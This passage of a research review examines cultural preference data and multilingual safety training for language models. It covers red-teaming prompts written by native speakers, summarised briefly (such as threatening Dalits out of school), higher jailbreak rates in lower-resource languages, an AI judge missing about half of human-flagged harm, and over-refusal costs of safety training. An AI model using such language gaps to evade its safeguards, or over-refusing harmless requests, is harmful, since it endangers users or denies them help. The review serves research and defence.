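| Gemma 2, Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Qwen 2.5, Arabic | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| Llama 3.1, Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Mistral, Arabic | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |

CARE did better in seven of the eight cases. In Arabic, the translated data produced about three-quarters of CARE's average gain, with roughly three times as many pairs. In Chinese, it produced hardly any. The translated Chinese set was only slightly larger than CARE's, although the paper emphasises that CARE beat datasets 3 to 17 times as large. The test had no Japanese version of UltraFeedback, so the comparison there was with a translated set from another source, with 17 times as many pairs as CARE's. That set lowered all four models'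 scores by 0.03 to 0.59 points, while CARE raised them by 0.01 to 0.48 points.

These comparisons change both the subject of the questions and who judged the answers. HelpSteer3, which has human judgements of general Chinese conversations, helps to separate the two. Training on it lowered the Chinese score of three of the four models, so human judgements in Chinese were not enough to improve those models when the questions were about a different subject.

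The questions seem to account for most of CARE's benefit. Guo and colleagues also tried CARE's questions with MAPO, which needs no human ratings. Averaged over four models and three languages, MAPO raised the score by 0.27 points, compared with 0.38 for DPO on the native speakers' ratings. MAPO's gain is surprisingly large, given that it favours agreement with the model's English answers. The comparison is imperfect because MAPO trains only on the model's own answers, while CARE's pairs draw on answers from nine models, including much larger ones. Still, the native speakers' ratings seem to have added a modest amount to the gain from the questions alone.

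The raters were also grading answers more than expressing personal preferences. They had a reference answer, looked for accuracy, relevance and detail, and were supposed to give less than 6 to any answer containing wrong information. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out controversial topics, and even their "opinion" questions tend to have a neutral answer. For example, a model asked whether Chinese people like stinky tofu should explain that some do and many don't. As a result, the raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.84 and 0.92. Two to five main raters per language were probably enough with so little room for disagreement, but a dataset about grief or religion would need many more.

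### Values, customs and style

The two studies measure different kinds of preference, and neither says much about a third.

The religious and secular condolences are an example of disagreement about values. Both answers can be accurate and well written, and which one is better depends on the reader.

Unlike preferences, answers about facts and customs can be wrong. One of CARE's questions is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. A French user planning a trip to Shanghai needs the same answer as a local. CARB, the test of cultural awareness for reward models, mostly covers this kind of knowledge too.

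Style and politeness concern how an answer sounds. CARE includes a question about whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names, and the highly rated answer explains that people usually use a title or a word such as "uncle" or "auntie". This tests whether a model can explain the rule, but a model that explains it well can still address an elderly user too casually.

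Models' style varies by language. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude's answers to the same 12 groups of prompts averaged 266 words in French and 205 in German, and that it used lists in 75% of the French answers and 64% of the German ones. The paper links the German result to German academic writing conventions, but this is a guess, since the study measured what Claude wrote and not what German readers like.

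The five-country survey also could not have found a national preference for a certain style, because all its answers were two or three sentences long and professional translators had produced the non-English versions from the same English originals. As the study itself argues, people cannot reveal a preference about something that doesn't vary between the answers. A better test would vary values and style separately. *CommunityBench* (2026) does something similar for groups on Reddit, asking annotators to consider an answer's stance, tone and relevance as separate criteria.

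### Is one label per language too coarse?

People's values probably differ more within countries than between them. If 60% of people in one country want a religious answer to a question about grief, and 40% do in another country of equal size, country explains only 4% of the variation in what people want. A model that gives everyone the same answer pleases half of them, and a model that adapts to each country pleases 60%. A model that adapted to each person could please everybody. Adapting to the country helps, but it still gives 40% of people in each country an answer they don't want, and they may find this more annoying from a chatbot that assumes their views from their language than from one that answers everyone the same way.

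The survey's results suggest that even 60% against 40% may be too large a gap for everyday prompts. However, the results don't distinguish the effect of country from that of language. Participants in each country other than India used a single language, and only the United States and India shared one, English. Indian participants chose between Hindi and English, splitting evenly, so the two groups probably also differ in education and income. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses European survey data to compare how well models match each social group with the average for that group's country and the average for all countries. This shows whether, for example, older people stand out everywhere or only in one place.

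The case for language-specific feedback is stronger for idiom, forms of address and local knowledge. These do vary within a country, but a speaker of the language is much more likely to know them than an outsider. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which of CARE's questions they could answer without looking anything up:

| Type of question | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people, places and things | 50% | 70% | 17% |
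| Social norms | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Everyday customs | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Proverbs, slang and literature | 56% | 20% | 23% |

Native speakers knew nearly all of the norms and customs, which are also the hardest things to find online. For Chinese norms and customs, the best of Google's top ten pages scored less than 3 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.6 for facts and 6.5 for proverbs and literature. People rarely write down what everyone around them already knows, so a speaker's judgement is most useful here. For facts and literature, a good reference book may be better than a randomly chosen speaker.

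Models also answered questions about a culture better in that culture's own language than in English, especially questions about proverbs and literature. The difference was clearest in Chinese, so a developer who tests a model only in English could underestimate its knowledge of China.

But people who speak the same language don't always share the same local knowledge. Arabic is spoken in more than 20 countries with different customs, and CARE had only two main Arab raters. One of its Chinese questions is about the basin of water that waiters bring in Guangdong restaurants, which someone from Beijing might not know. Only 101 of CARE's 3,490 questions concern a single region within a country, so its evidence that one group of speakers can judge for a whole language comes mainly from questions whose answers apply nationwide. The same difficulty affects local harms, as with the Filipino prompt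 about the Badjao.

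## Does safety training need examples of locally specific harm?

Speakers of a language can recognise some harms that outsiders miss. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which language models gave unsafe answers more often in lower-resource languages. This can happen for two reasons. A model may refuse a request in English but not in Swahili, in which case developers can try to carry its English behaviour over. Or it may not recognise a local harm in any language. Training examples from people who do recognise such harms seem the obvious remedy for the second problem, but only one experiment has tested this directly, and its results are odd.

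### Who decides what counts as local?

For that experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts that might lead a model to say something harmful. The writers produced 7,419 prompts in nine categories, such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm. They also translated each prompt into English and labelled the harm as global (66% of prompts) or local (34%). The collection is public as Aya Red-teaming (red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail).

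One local prompt, in Hindi, asks how to threaten Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, into leaving school. Another, in Arabic, asks for words to insult a Lebanese person.

Aakanksha and colleagues define local harm as harm that takes cultural or historical context to grasp fully. But they asked the writers whether a prompt was harmful everywhere or only in specific cultures or languages, which is a slightly different question. In one example from their instructions, someone asks in Punjabi about the best way to consume marijuana. Writers were to mark this as local because many countries allow the drug, but it takes little knowledge of Punjab to see why the question might be a problem. The prompt about the Badjao does take local knowledge to recognise as harmful, yet keeping a minority out of school would be wrong anywhere.

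Another example in the instructions fits both definitions. A mother asks in Persian how to make sure her "little monkey" grows up healthy. The phrase is affectionate in some languages but, according to the instructions, very offensive in Persian.

The share of prompts marked as global ranges from 51% in Filipino to 81% in Arabic. Filipino speakers are unlikely to face two and a half times as many local harms as Arabic speakers, so the prompt writers probably chose different topics or understood the label differently. According to the instructions, many submissions had this label wrong.

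Some of the published examples are debatable too. One French prompt marked as local is a request for ideas to expose police incompetence and reduce police funding, which is ordinary politics in many countries. A prompt about seppuku, a historical form of ritual suicide in Japan, is also marked as local, although people everywhere recognise suicide as a harm.

### Training on local harm, global harm or both

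Aakanksha and colleagues took 50 global and 50 local human-written prompts in each of six languages. They left out Serbian and Filipino, which their model did not support, so they did not train on the Badjao prompt. Cohere's Command R+ rephrased the 600 prompts to make more of them. Command R+ and a large Aya 23 model then each answered every prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This gave 5,457 preference pairs, about nine for each original prompt.

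In the main experiment, the team mixed these with 30,000 general pairs, so that about 15% of the data concerned safety. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model to imitate the chosen answers and then applied DPO. They also trained versions whose safety examples were all global or all local. GPT-4 judged whether each version's answers to the human-written prompts were harmful:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Reduction | Harmful answers to global prompts | Reduction |
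|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 59.3% | 12.2% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 71.1% | 8.0% | 77.8% |
| Both | 10.6% | 59.7% | 12.9% | 64.3% |

The reductions are relative to the starting model, which must have given harmful answers to about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global ones.

The six languages have 1,790 local prompts. If the team tested all of them, the model trained only on examples of global harm gave about 192 harmful answers. Strangely, adding local examples prevented only about two of these, while replacing the global examples with local ones prevented about 56.

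The versions might have been trained on different amounts of safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues do not report how many safety examples each one had, although they mention data volume as a possible reason why training on both kinds did slightly better against local harm than training on global harm alone. If they split the 5,457 pairs by type, each single-type version had roughly half as many as the version with both. In that case, extra data can't explain why local-only training did best, because the version with both kinds would have been trained on all the same local examples and still gave more harmful answers to local prompts.

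The difference may also simply come from an unusual training run. After the imitation stage, the local-only model gave harmful answers to 10.9% of local prompts, compared with 10.5% for the model trained on both kinds of examples, so using only local examples had no advantage at that stage. DPO then lowered the local-only model's rate to 7.6%, while the other model's rate barely changed, at 10.6%. With this many prompts, the 3-point difference is too large to attribute to the test, but the paper gives only one result for each combination, and a second run might come out differently.

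There could also be a real effect. Training on requests whose malice is hidden behind a local reference may teach a model to consider a request's purpose, which would also help with blunter requests. To test this, a team could train several versions of a model on equal numbers of global and local pairs, leaving some groups out of the training data. If training on prompts about Dalits made a model safer on prompts about Roma people, the model would have learned something more general than a list of groups.

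Most of the safety gain came from training the model to imitate chosen answers, rather than from preference training. On a second test, made by translating the English prompts, the starting model gave harmful answers 31.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the version that had only imitated chosen answers and 14.2% for the version with DPO added. DPO did improve general helpfulness, raising the win rate against the starting model from 67.4% to 71%, but it made the model worse at translation.

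### The rise in French

Overall, harm fell in all six languages, by as much as 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi. French had the smallest reduction, 32.1% (the paper's introduction gives the smallest as 37%), and French answers to local prompts became more harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues do not explain this, saying only that more research is needed.

The label may be part of the problem. If many French local prompts resemble the one about police funding, a model that has become more helpful will answer them more fully, and GPT-4 may count the fuller answers as more harmful. Reading the French answers would quickly show whether this happened.

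French also affects the comparison between the two kinds of harm. It makes up 20% of the local prompts but 12% of the global ones, while Arabic makes up 9% of the local prompts and 20% of the global ones. If the overall figures give every prompt equal weight, global harm will seem easier to reduce partly because more of its prompts are in Arabic, the language that improved most.

### What GPT-4 missed

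GPT-4 both picked the chosen answers and judged the results, so it could miss the same harm twice. As a check, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers to rate a sample of the answers. The speakers found roughly twice as much harm:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| DPO without the imitation stage | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
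| DPO after the imitation stage | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |
| Imitation stage only | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |

The team are generous in calling this a high level of agreement, because Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is only about 0.4 for each model. When GPT-4 and people disagreed, GPT-4 was also usually the more lenient. For the starting model, the figures imply that people objected to about 30% of answers that GPT-4 accepted, while GPT-4 objected to about 4% that people accepted. GPT-4 therefore missed about half of the answers that people considered harmful, and about 60% after DPO.

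People and GPT-4 still ranked the four models in the same order, so the training did reduce harm. The improvement from DPO after imitation was 46% according to people and 53% according to GPT-4. But a developer relying on GPT-4 would think about one answer in seven was still harmful, whereas native speakers objected to nearly one in three.

These human ratings combine local and global prompts, so they can't show whether GPT-4 misses local harm more often than global harm, which Aakanksha and colleagues consider possible. If it does, the reported rates understate local harm more than global harm, and the comparison between the three training mixtures may also change. Asking the same raters to judge the local-only version would be a cheap way to find out, and would help answer this section's question more than another thousand synthetic prompts would.

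### Copying the model's English caution

Developers may not need new judgements for harms that people recognise everywhere. If a model already refuses a request in English, they can train it to refuse that request in other languages.

Zhao and colleagues do this by comparing how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one in each language. Their measure, the reward gap, uses the model's average log-probability per token:

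$$G = \frac{\log \pi(y_{\text{safe}}|x)}{|y_{\text{safe}}|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_{\text{unsafe}}|x)}{|y_{\text{unsafe}}|}$$

Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens in an answer, keeps a short refusal from looking more probable just because it is short. For Llama 3.1, the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The model gave harmful answers to 9% of the English requests and 57% of the Swahili ones, and languages in between mostly followed the same pattern.

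Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), trains the model to match the English gap in the other language:

$$L_{\text{MPO}} = \big(\beta\, G_{\text{target}} - G_{\text{English}}\big)^2 + \big\|h_{\text{English}} - h_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2$$

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term keeps the model's internal representation of the English prompt (h) close to its original value, so that training doesn't damage its English. DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing the safe and unsafe answers apart, which makes the model more likely to learn from mistakes in a clumsy translation.

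Zhao and colleagues used only 100 English safety pairs, machine-translated into six languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, they measured the share of requests that did not get a proper refusal, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Before training | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
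| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Average of six languages | 31.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% |

Gemma 2 was safer to begin with. MPO lowered its average from 11.0% to 6.8%, while DPO barely changed it. General test scores stayed about the same for both models.

MPO is less suitable for preventing local harm, because its target is the model's existing gap in English. Suppose the English gap for the Badjao prompt is only 0.1, because the model does not detect the harm in the question, while the Filipino gap is 0.5. With β at 1, the loss is smallest when the Filipino gap shrinks to 0.1, so MPO would make the Filipino answers less safe, even if a Filipino speaker had labelled the pair correctly.

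### A model that teaches itself

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, remove the need for example answers as well. They use the same model as both teacher and student. For a harmful request in Bengali:

1. The student sees only the Bengali request.
2. The teacher sees the Bengali request, an English version of it, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
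3. One of them writes an answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

The word that begins a refusal determines what kind of answer follows, while a comma has very little effect. The method therefore weights each token by the teacher's confidence multiplied by one minus the student's probability for the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9, the weight is 0.81 when the student gives that token a probability of 10%, but only 0.09 when the student gives it 90%.

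Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the main judge. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 later ranked the methods in the same order. When the student model wrote the answers, the share of harmful or unusable answers from Llama 3 on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. It also fell in two languages that were not in the training data, from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese.

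The English version of the request was important to this result. When the teacher had only the instruction to reason in English, the average fell no lower than 8.0%, and Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 48.2% to 34.6%. With both the instruction and the English request, the test score stayed at 48.2%.

Qwen3 became much safer in Swahili after training on teacher-written answers, but it still could not write the language. After training, 57.1% of its Swahili responses were unusable text and only 6.7% were unsafe answers, for a combined 63.8%.

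MPO did worse than ordinary DPO on Llama 3 in this study, averaging 11.8% against 8.4%, although it had clearly beaten DPO in the paper that introduced it. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different training requests. Still, the new method beat its rivals in both papers, perhaps partly because each team tuned its own method more carefully. Both papers also found, more dependably, that a model can apply much of its English caution in languages where it previously failed to do so.

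Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs strong safeguards in English and good translations of the requests. Both conditions are easy to meet for a request about weapons, but they fail for the Persian "little monkey" because the offence disappears in the English translation. The teacher would receive a mother's question about her baby and give friendly advice, and the student would learn to do the same.

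### How far does refusal training spread?

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether English examples are enough, using their synthetic refusal data in 12 European languages. They started from two Llama models whose safety training was disabled, so that almost all the caution they measured afterwards came from the new DPO training. Automatic classifiers judged the answers to 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table gives the average share of harmful answers in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the team treat as the lower-resource languages:

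| Training data | Number of pairs | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. That fits the results for the larger model, which gave harmful answers in Slovenian 19.8% of the time after English-only training and 1.5% after training on a balanced mixture of all 12 languages. But the smaller model was safer after English-only training, even though the paper's text describes the balanced mixture as best for both models. The mixture also had 12 times as many pairs as the English-only set, so the larger model might have needed more examples rather than more languages. A run with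 34,668 English pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

A separate set of runs avoids this problem. The team trained the smaller model on one language at a time, always with 2,889 pairs. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, English training left fewer harmful answers than training in the language itself. The average rates were 2.7% after English training and 3.4% after same-language training. For Latvian, they were 6.2% and 8.1%. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of requests.

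English training caused a different problem for the smaller model, which often answered in the wrong language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe, but a Slovak speaker who doesn't read English won't understand it. Feedback in each language may therefore be more useful for making refusals readable than for teaching the model what to refuse.

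All the requests in this dataset fall into 14 broad categories, such as fraud, hate and violent crime. The results support reusing English judgements for those categories in European languages, but they provide no evidence about harms the English categories leave out.

### Does harm look the same inside the model?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found little sign in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili that a model has one internal concept of harm, which it applies in every language. The success of English training might suggest that such a concept exists.

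Native speakers on the team corrected machine translations of harmful English questions. They then rewrote each question to fit local life while keeping its harmful intent. The researchers fed both versions to several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each question.

To see whether harm registers in the same way across languages, they took the average activation for harmful questions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gives a direction r for each language. They then calculated how much of the English direction reappears in the other language:

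$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

If harmful text shifts a model's activations by 10 units in English and by 1 unit along the same direction in Hausa, the retained share is 10%. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, the share was between −8% and 9% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%.

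Local wording made little difference. In Llama, Swahili retained 27.3% with the literal translations and 27.7% with the rewritten questions. In every language, the shifts for the two versions pointed in almost the same direction. These models' link to English was just as weak without unfamiliar cultural references, so those references can't be the main cause. However, the rewritten questions put familiar harms in a local setting, so they don't test whether a model recognises a harm with no English counterpart.

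Oppong and colleagues rightly call their evidence correlational. A model might recognise harm in Hausa through activations that don't resemble the English ones, or it might just be bad at the language. One model inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers, and Amharic words break into so many tokens that the measurements may be distorted. But in one example, Mistral apparently understood a harmful request and wrote a coherent answer in Swahili, which is the best evidence that poor comprehension isn't the whole problem.

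Caution learned in English may still transfer to these languages even if their link to English is weak before training. Qin and colleagues made Llama 3 much safer in Swahili without any Swahili training data. Measuring the model's activations before and after such training would show whether it strengthens the link to English or works in some other way. Nobody has tried this in Twi or Hausa, where models are weaker.

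### Who pays for extra caution?

Safety training can also make a model less useful on harmless questions. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this cost in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used questions that sound sensitive but are safe to answer, and compared each of four large models with a version whose safety training was disabled. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The cost in a language is the share of comparisons that the version without safety training won:

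$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{version without safety training gives the more helpful answer in } L)$$

If that share were 55% in English and 65% in Korean, Korean users would be worse off by 10 percentage points. Comparing two versions of the same model this way helps separate the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in Korean.

Yoon and colleagues found that, with most of the models, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, often while improving safety less. Even in Chinese, where safety improved about as much as in English, helpfulness usually fell more. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had less effect there.

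Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest of the three sets of questions. On the other two, the versions with and without safety training refused about equally often, but the safety-trained version gave fewer practical details, which a developer who counted only refusals would miss.

Part of the difference may come from the questions, which GPT-4o translated from English. A question about killing a computer process is obviously harmless to an English-speaking programmer, but a literal Thai translation could sound violent, and the safety-trained model would then be reacting to the odd wording. Harmless questions written by Thai speakers would be a fairer test.

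Harmless examples would be useful for local harm as well. If every prompt about the Badjao in a training set is hostile, a model may learn to refuse any mention of them, and a teacher asking how to enrol Badjao children would get no help. Krasnodębska and colleagues' dataset has this weakness for its own categories, because the chosen answer is always a refusal. The best result in Aakanksha and colleagues' experiment raises the same doubt. The local-only model may have learned to recognise malice better than the others, or it may have become more likely to refuse any prompt. Their general test, which avoids cultural references, can't show which of these happened, but a test with a few hundred harmless questions about the same groups could.

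## How should preference data be collected from speakers of many languages?

Several of the tests proposed so far, including harmless questions about groups such as the Badjao, need speakers of a language to write prompts and judge answers. Four existing collections of human preferences each have features that are useful for organising this work, but none combines a broad range of speakers, several languages and local questions.

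### Four ways to collect judgements

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Aakanksha and colleagues' *Multilingual Alignment Prism*, has the most varied participants. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer good. All participants had to speak English.

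OpenAssistant relied on volunteers for almost everything. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, answered as the assistant and ranked one another's answers, in 35 languages (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The guidelines told them not to rank answers by their personal beliefs, so the rankings reflect judgements of quality more than personal opinions.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset covers 13 languages besides English, but they account for only 8,063 of its roughly 40,000 response pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took the multilingual prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Two models answered each prompt, and paid annotators fluent in the language compared the answers. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual pairs, and Indonesian makes up 2%, or about 170.

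For INDOPREF, native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch and adapted others, such as maths and coding tasks, from existing material. Wiyono and colleagues then had two groups of native speakers rate the relevance and fluency of each answer separately.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged | Judges per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The participants | The same participants | 1 | Not measurable |
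| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Other volunteers | Several | Rankings merged by a voting rule |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | ChatGPT users | Paid annotators | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.857, after filtering |
| INDOPREF | Native speakers | Native speakers | 2 groups | Alpha 0.965 for relevance, 0.862 for fluency |

### Why high agreement can mislead

Wang and colleagues calculated HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.857 after removing much of the disagreement, so it is weaker evidence that speakers agree than it appears. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). For each pair, the team kept the three scores that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2.

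Suppose five people give scores of +3, +2, +2, −2 and −3. The rule keeps the first three scores and records a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five people strongly preferred the first answer. If only three people judge a pair and give +2, +1 and −2, the rule drops the pair. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work, but kappa calculated from the remaining scores doesn't measure how far speakers agree.

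INDOPREF's figures have a different weakness, which Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge: it had few annotators from a narrow demographic range, and similar people tend to agree. PRISM has no comparable figure because each person rated answers only in their own conversations. However, 14 participants, seven religious and seven not, happened to ask whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question still preferred different answers.

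### Who is missing?

PRISM includes people from many countries, but all of them speak English, and they are disproportionately White, Western and educated. OpenAssistant accepted anyone, but of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. Its large share of Spanish came from publicity by well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, so its mix of languages partly reflects who had heard of the project.

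HelpSteer3 has no Arabic, Hindi or African languages. It also groups Simplified and Traditional Chinese together, although 12.9% of the annotators for the multilingual part were in mainland China, 6.0% in Taiwan and 2.5% in Hong Kong. More than three times as many annotators were in Spain as in Mexico, which has over twice Spain's population. INDOPREF gives no regional breakdown, although Indonesia has hundreds of local languages and many of their speakers use Indonesian as a second language.

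### A protocol in seven steps

These gaps, together with the failures in earlier experiments, suggest the following protocol:

1. Speakers of the language write the prompts.
2. Each prompt gets several answers that differ in content, values and style.
3. The team recruits annotators by region and dialect and pays them fairly.
4. Annotators rate language quality, correctness and cultural fit separately, then choose the answer they prefer.
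5. They mark how widely each judgement applies.
6. The team keeps every individual judgement.
7. Other speakers write and rate a separate test set.

No study has tested the whole protocol, so the case for it rests on the evidence for each step.

### Getting useful prompts and answers

Translated prompts leave out local questions, and prompts from real conversations can have gaps too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts in HelpSteer3 are fairly easy, because they date from before April 2023, when models were weaker, especially outside English, and users may have asked less of them. The team also removed unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset is of little use for studying harm.

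The instructions given to prompt writers strongly affect what they write about. PRISM's participants tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture when they could choose any topic, but brought up abortion, gender and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict when asked for controversial ones. A team that wants local questions should therefore ask each writer for a set number of them, alongside everyday and disputed ones.

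Finding people to write prompts is probably the easy part of collecting preference data. OpenAssistant's volunteers enjoyed writing prompts so much that the project needed a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Of its 66,497 conversations, 52,159 contained only an opening prompt.

The answers need as much planning as the prompts, because separate answers from one model tend to be alike. Negatively correlated sampling addresses this problem. PRISM shows a similar effect. After the opening message, participants compared two answers from the same model and scored them closer together than answers from different models.

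However, some of the answers that people rank should come from the model being trained. OpenAssistant's reward models were trained on rankings of answers written by people, but were then used to score answers written by a language model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this is partly why RLHF helped their models less consistently than it had helped InstructGPT.

A sensible set of answers would include one from the model the team wants to train and two or three from other models instructed to take a different view or tone. In a language that models write badly, a speaker should also write one, or annotators will have no natural wording to choose. Some pairs will be tied and show no preference, which presumably explains why INDOPREF has about a fifth fewer pairs than its ratings could have produced.

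### Recruiting by region and dialect

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how satisfied different groups were with it. When only White participants chose, the sample as a whole seemed more satisfied than when a representative group chose, but non-White participants were less satisfied.

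The same could happen to speakers of a minority dialect. For Arabic, a team could set quotas for the Gulf, the Levant, Egypt and the Maghreb, and report results for each region as well as the average. It should also limit how many judgements one person can contribute, since a few enthusiasts supplied a large share of OpenAssistant's data.

Pay affects who takes part. Unpaid work suits people with free time and an interest in AI, which may help explain why so many OpenAssistant contributors were young men. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour. Translated, the company that managed HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators, pays active annotators at least the local minimum wage and lets them appeal against bad reviews. Attracting teachers or nurses may take considerably more than the minimum wage in some countries.

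The forms should be in the annotators' own language. Wang and colleagues and the Community Alignment team both asked for a short justification in English for every choice, which excludes people who don't write English.

### What to ask annotators

A single preference label doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. A Korean annotator might reject an answer because it gets a date wrong or because it addresses an older reader too casually, and these faults need different remedies. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators rate correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and tick a box if the phrasing is awkward, but none of the five ratings covers cultural fit.

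Separate ratings also show where people agree. INDOPREF's two groups agreed less about fluency than about relevance, even though the annotators were few and similar. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. The average for reflecting their own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so some cared a great deal and others hardly at all. A team could therefore use fewer judges per answer for correctness than for cultural fit.

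Anyone asked to label a judgement as general or local needs a precise question. Aakanksha and colleagues' prompt writers often chose the wrong label, perhaps because it did not separate where something is harmful from who can recognise the harm. Guo and colleagues labelled each CARE question's culture separately from its geographic scope, which ranged from part of a country to the whole world.

An annotator could answer two questions about each judgement: "Would an outsider need local knowledge to make the same judgement?" and "Would people agree with it only in your region, across your country or everywhere?" A speaker from another region should check some of the answers, because people don't always know which of their customs are local. Judgements found to be general are then candidates for reuse in other languages.

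Annotators in every language also need the same training examples. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's English annotators often called one answer "better", while Translated's annotators more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Without shared examples, a team could mistake differences between annotation companies for cultural differences.

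### Keeping disagreement in the data

OpenAssistant merged its rankings with Tideman's method, a voting rule that gives priority to the strongest majorities. If two people rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged ranking is A, B, C, which doesn't include the third person's preference for B over A. If that person is the only one from a certain region, readers can't tell from the merged data that the region might differ.

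PRISM avoids this by linking every rating to an anonymous participant and a detailed profile. Developers can still train one model for everyone on such data, without pretending that people agree. If a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, and d is the difference between the two answers' scores, a reward model can minimise:

$$L = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, where d is the difference between the two answers' scores and p is the share of people who prefer the first answer. If three of five people prefer it, the best score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Keeping only the majority label sets p to 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart as if all five had agreed.

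Some disagreement between annotators is carelessness. A team can estimate how much by showing them a few of the same pairs again a week or two later. If annotators often reverse their own choices, probably either the two responses are close in quality or the annotators are not paying attention. If two groups each stick to opposite choices, the disagreement is real and worth keeping in the data.

### How large a test needs to be

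People who didn't supply the training data should write and rate the test, or it may only show that the model has learned a few people's tastes. The test shouldn't be a translation either, because Zhang and colleagues found that scores on a translated benchmark are a poor measure of cultural performance. AI judges can't yet replace the human raters, given how much harm GPT-4 missed in Aakanksha and colleagues' experiment.

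Human tests need to be larger than most of those in earlier studies. Suppose a trained model would win 55% of comparisons with the original if every speaker could vote. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this lead, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. For a true win rate p, the number of comparisons is:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

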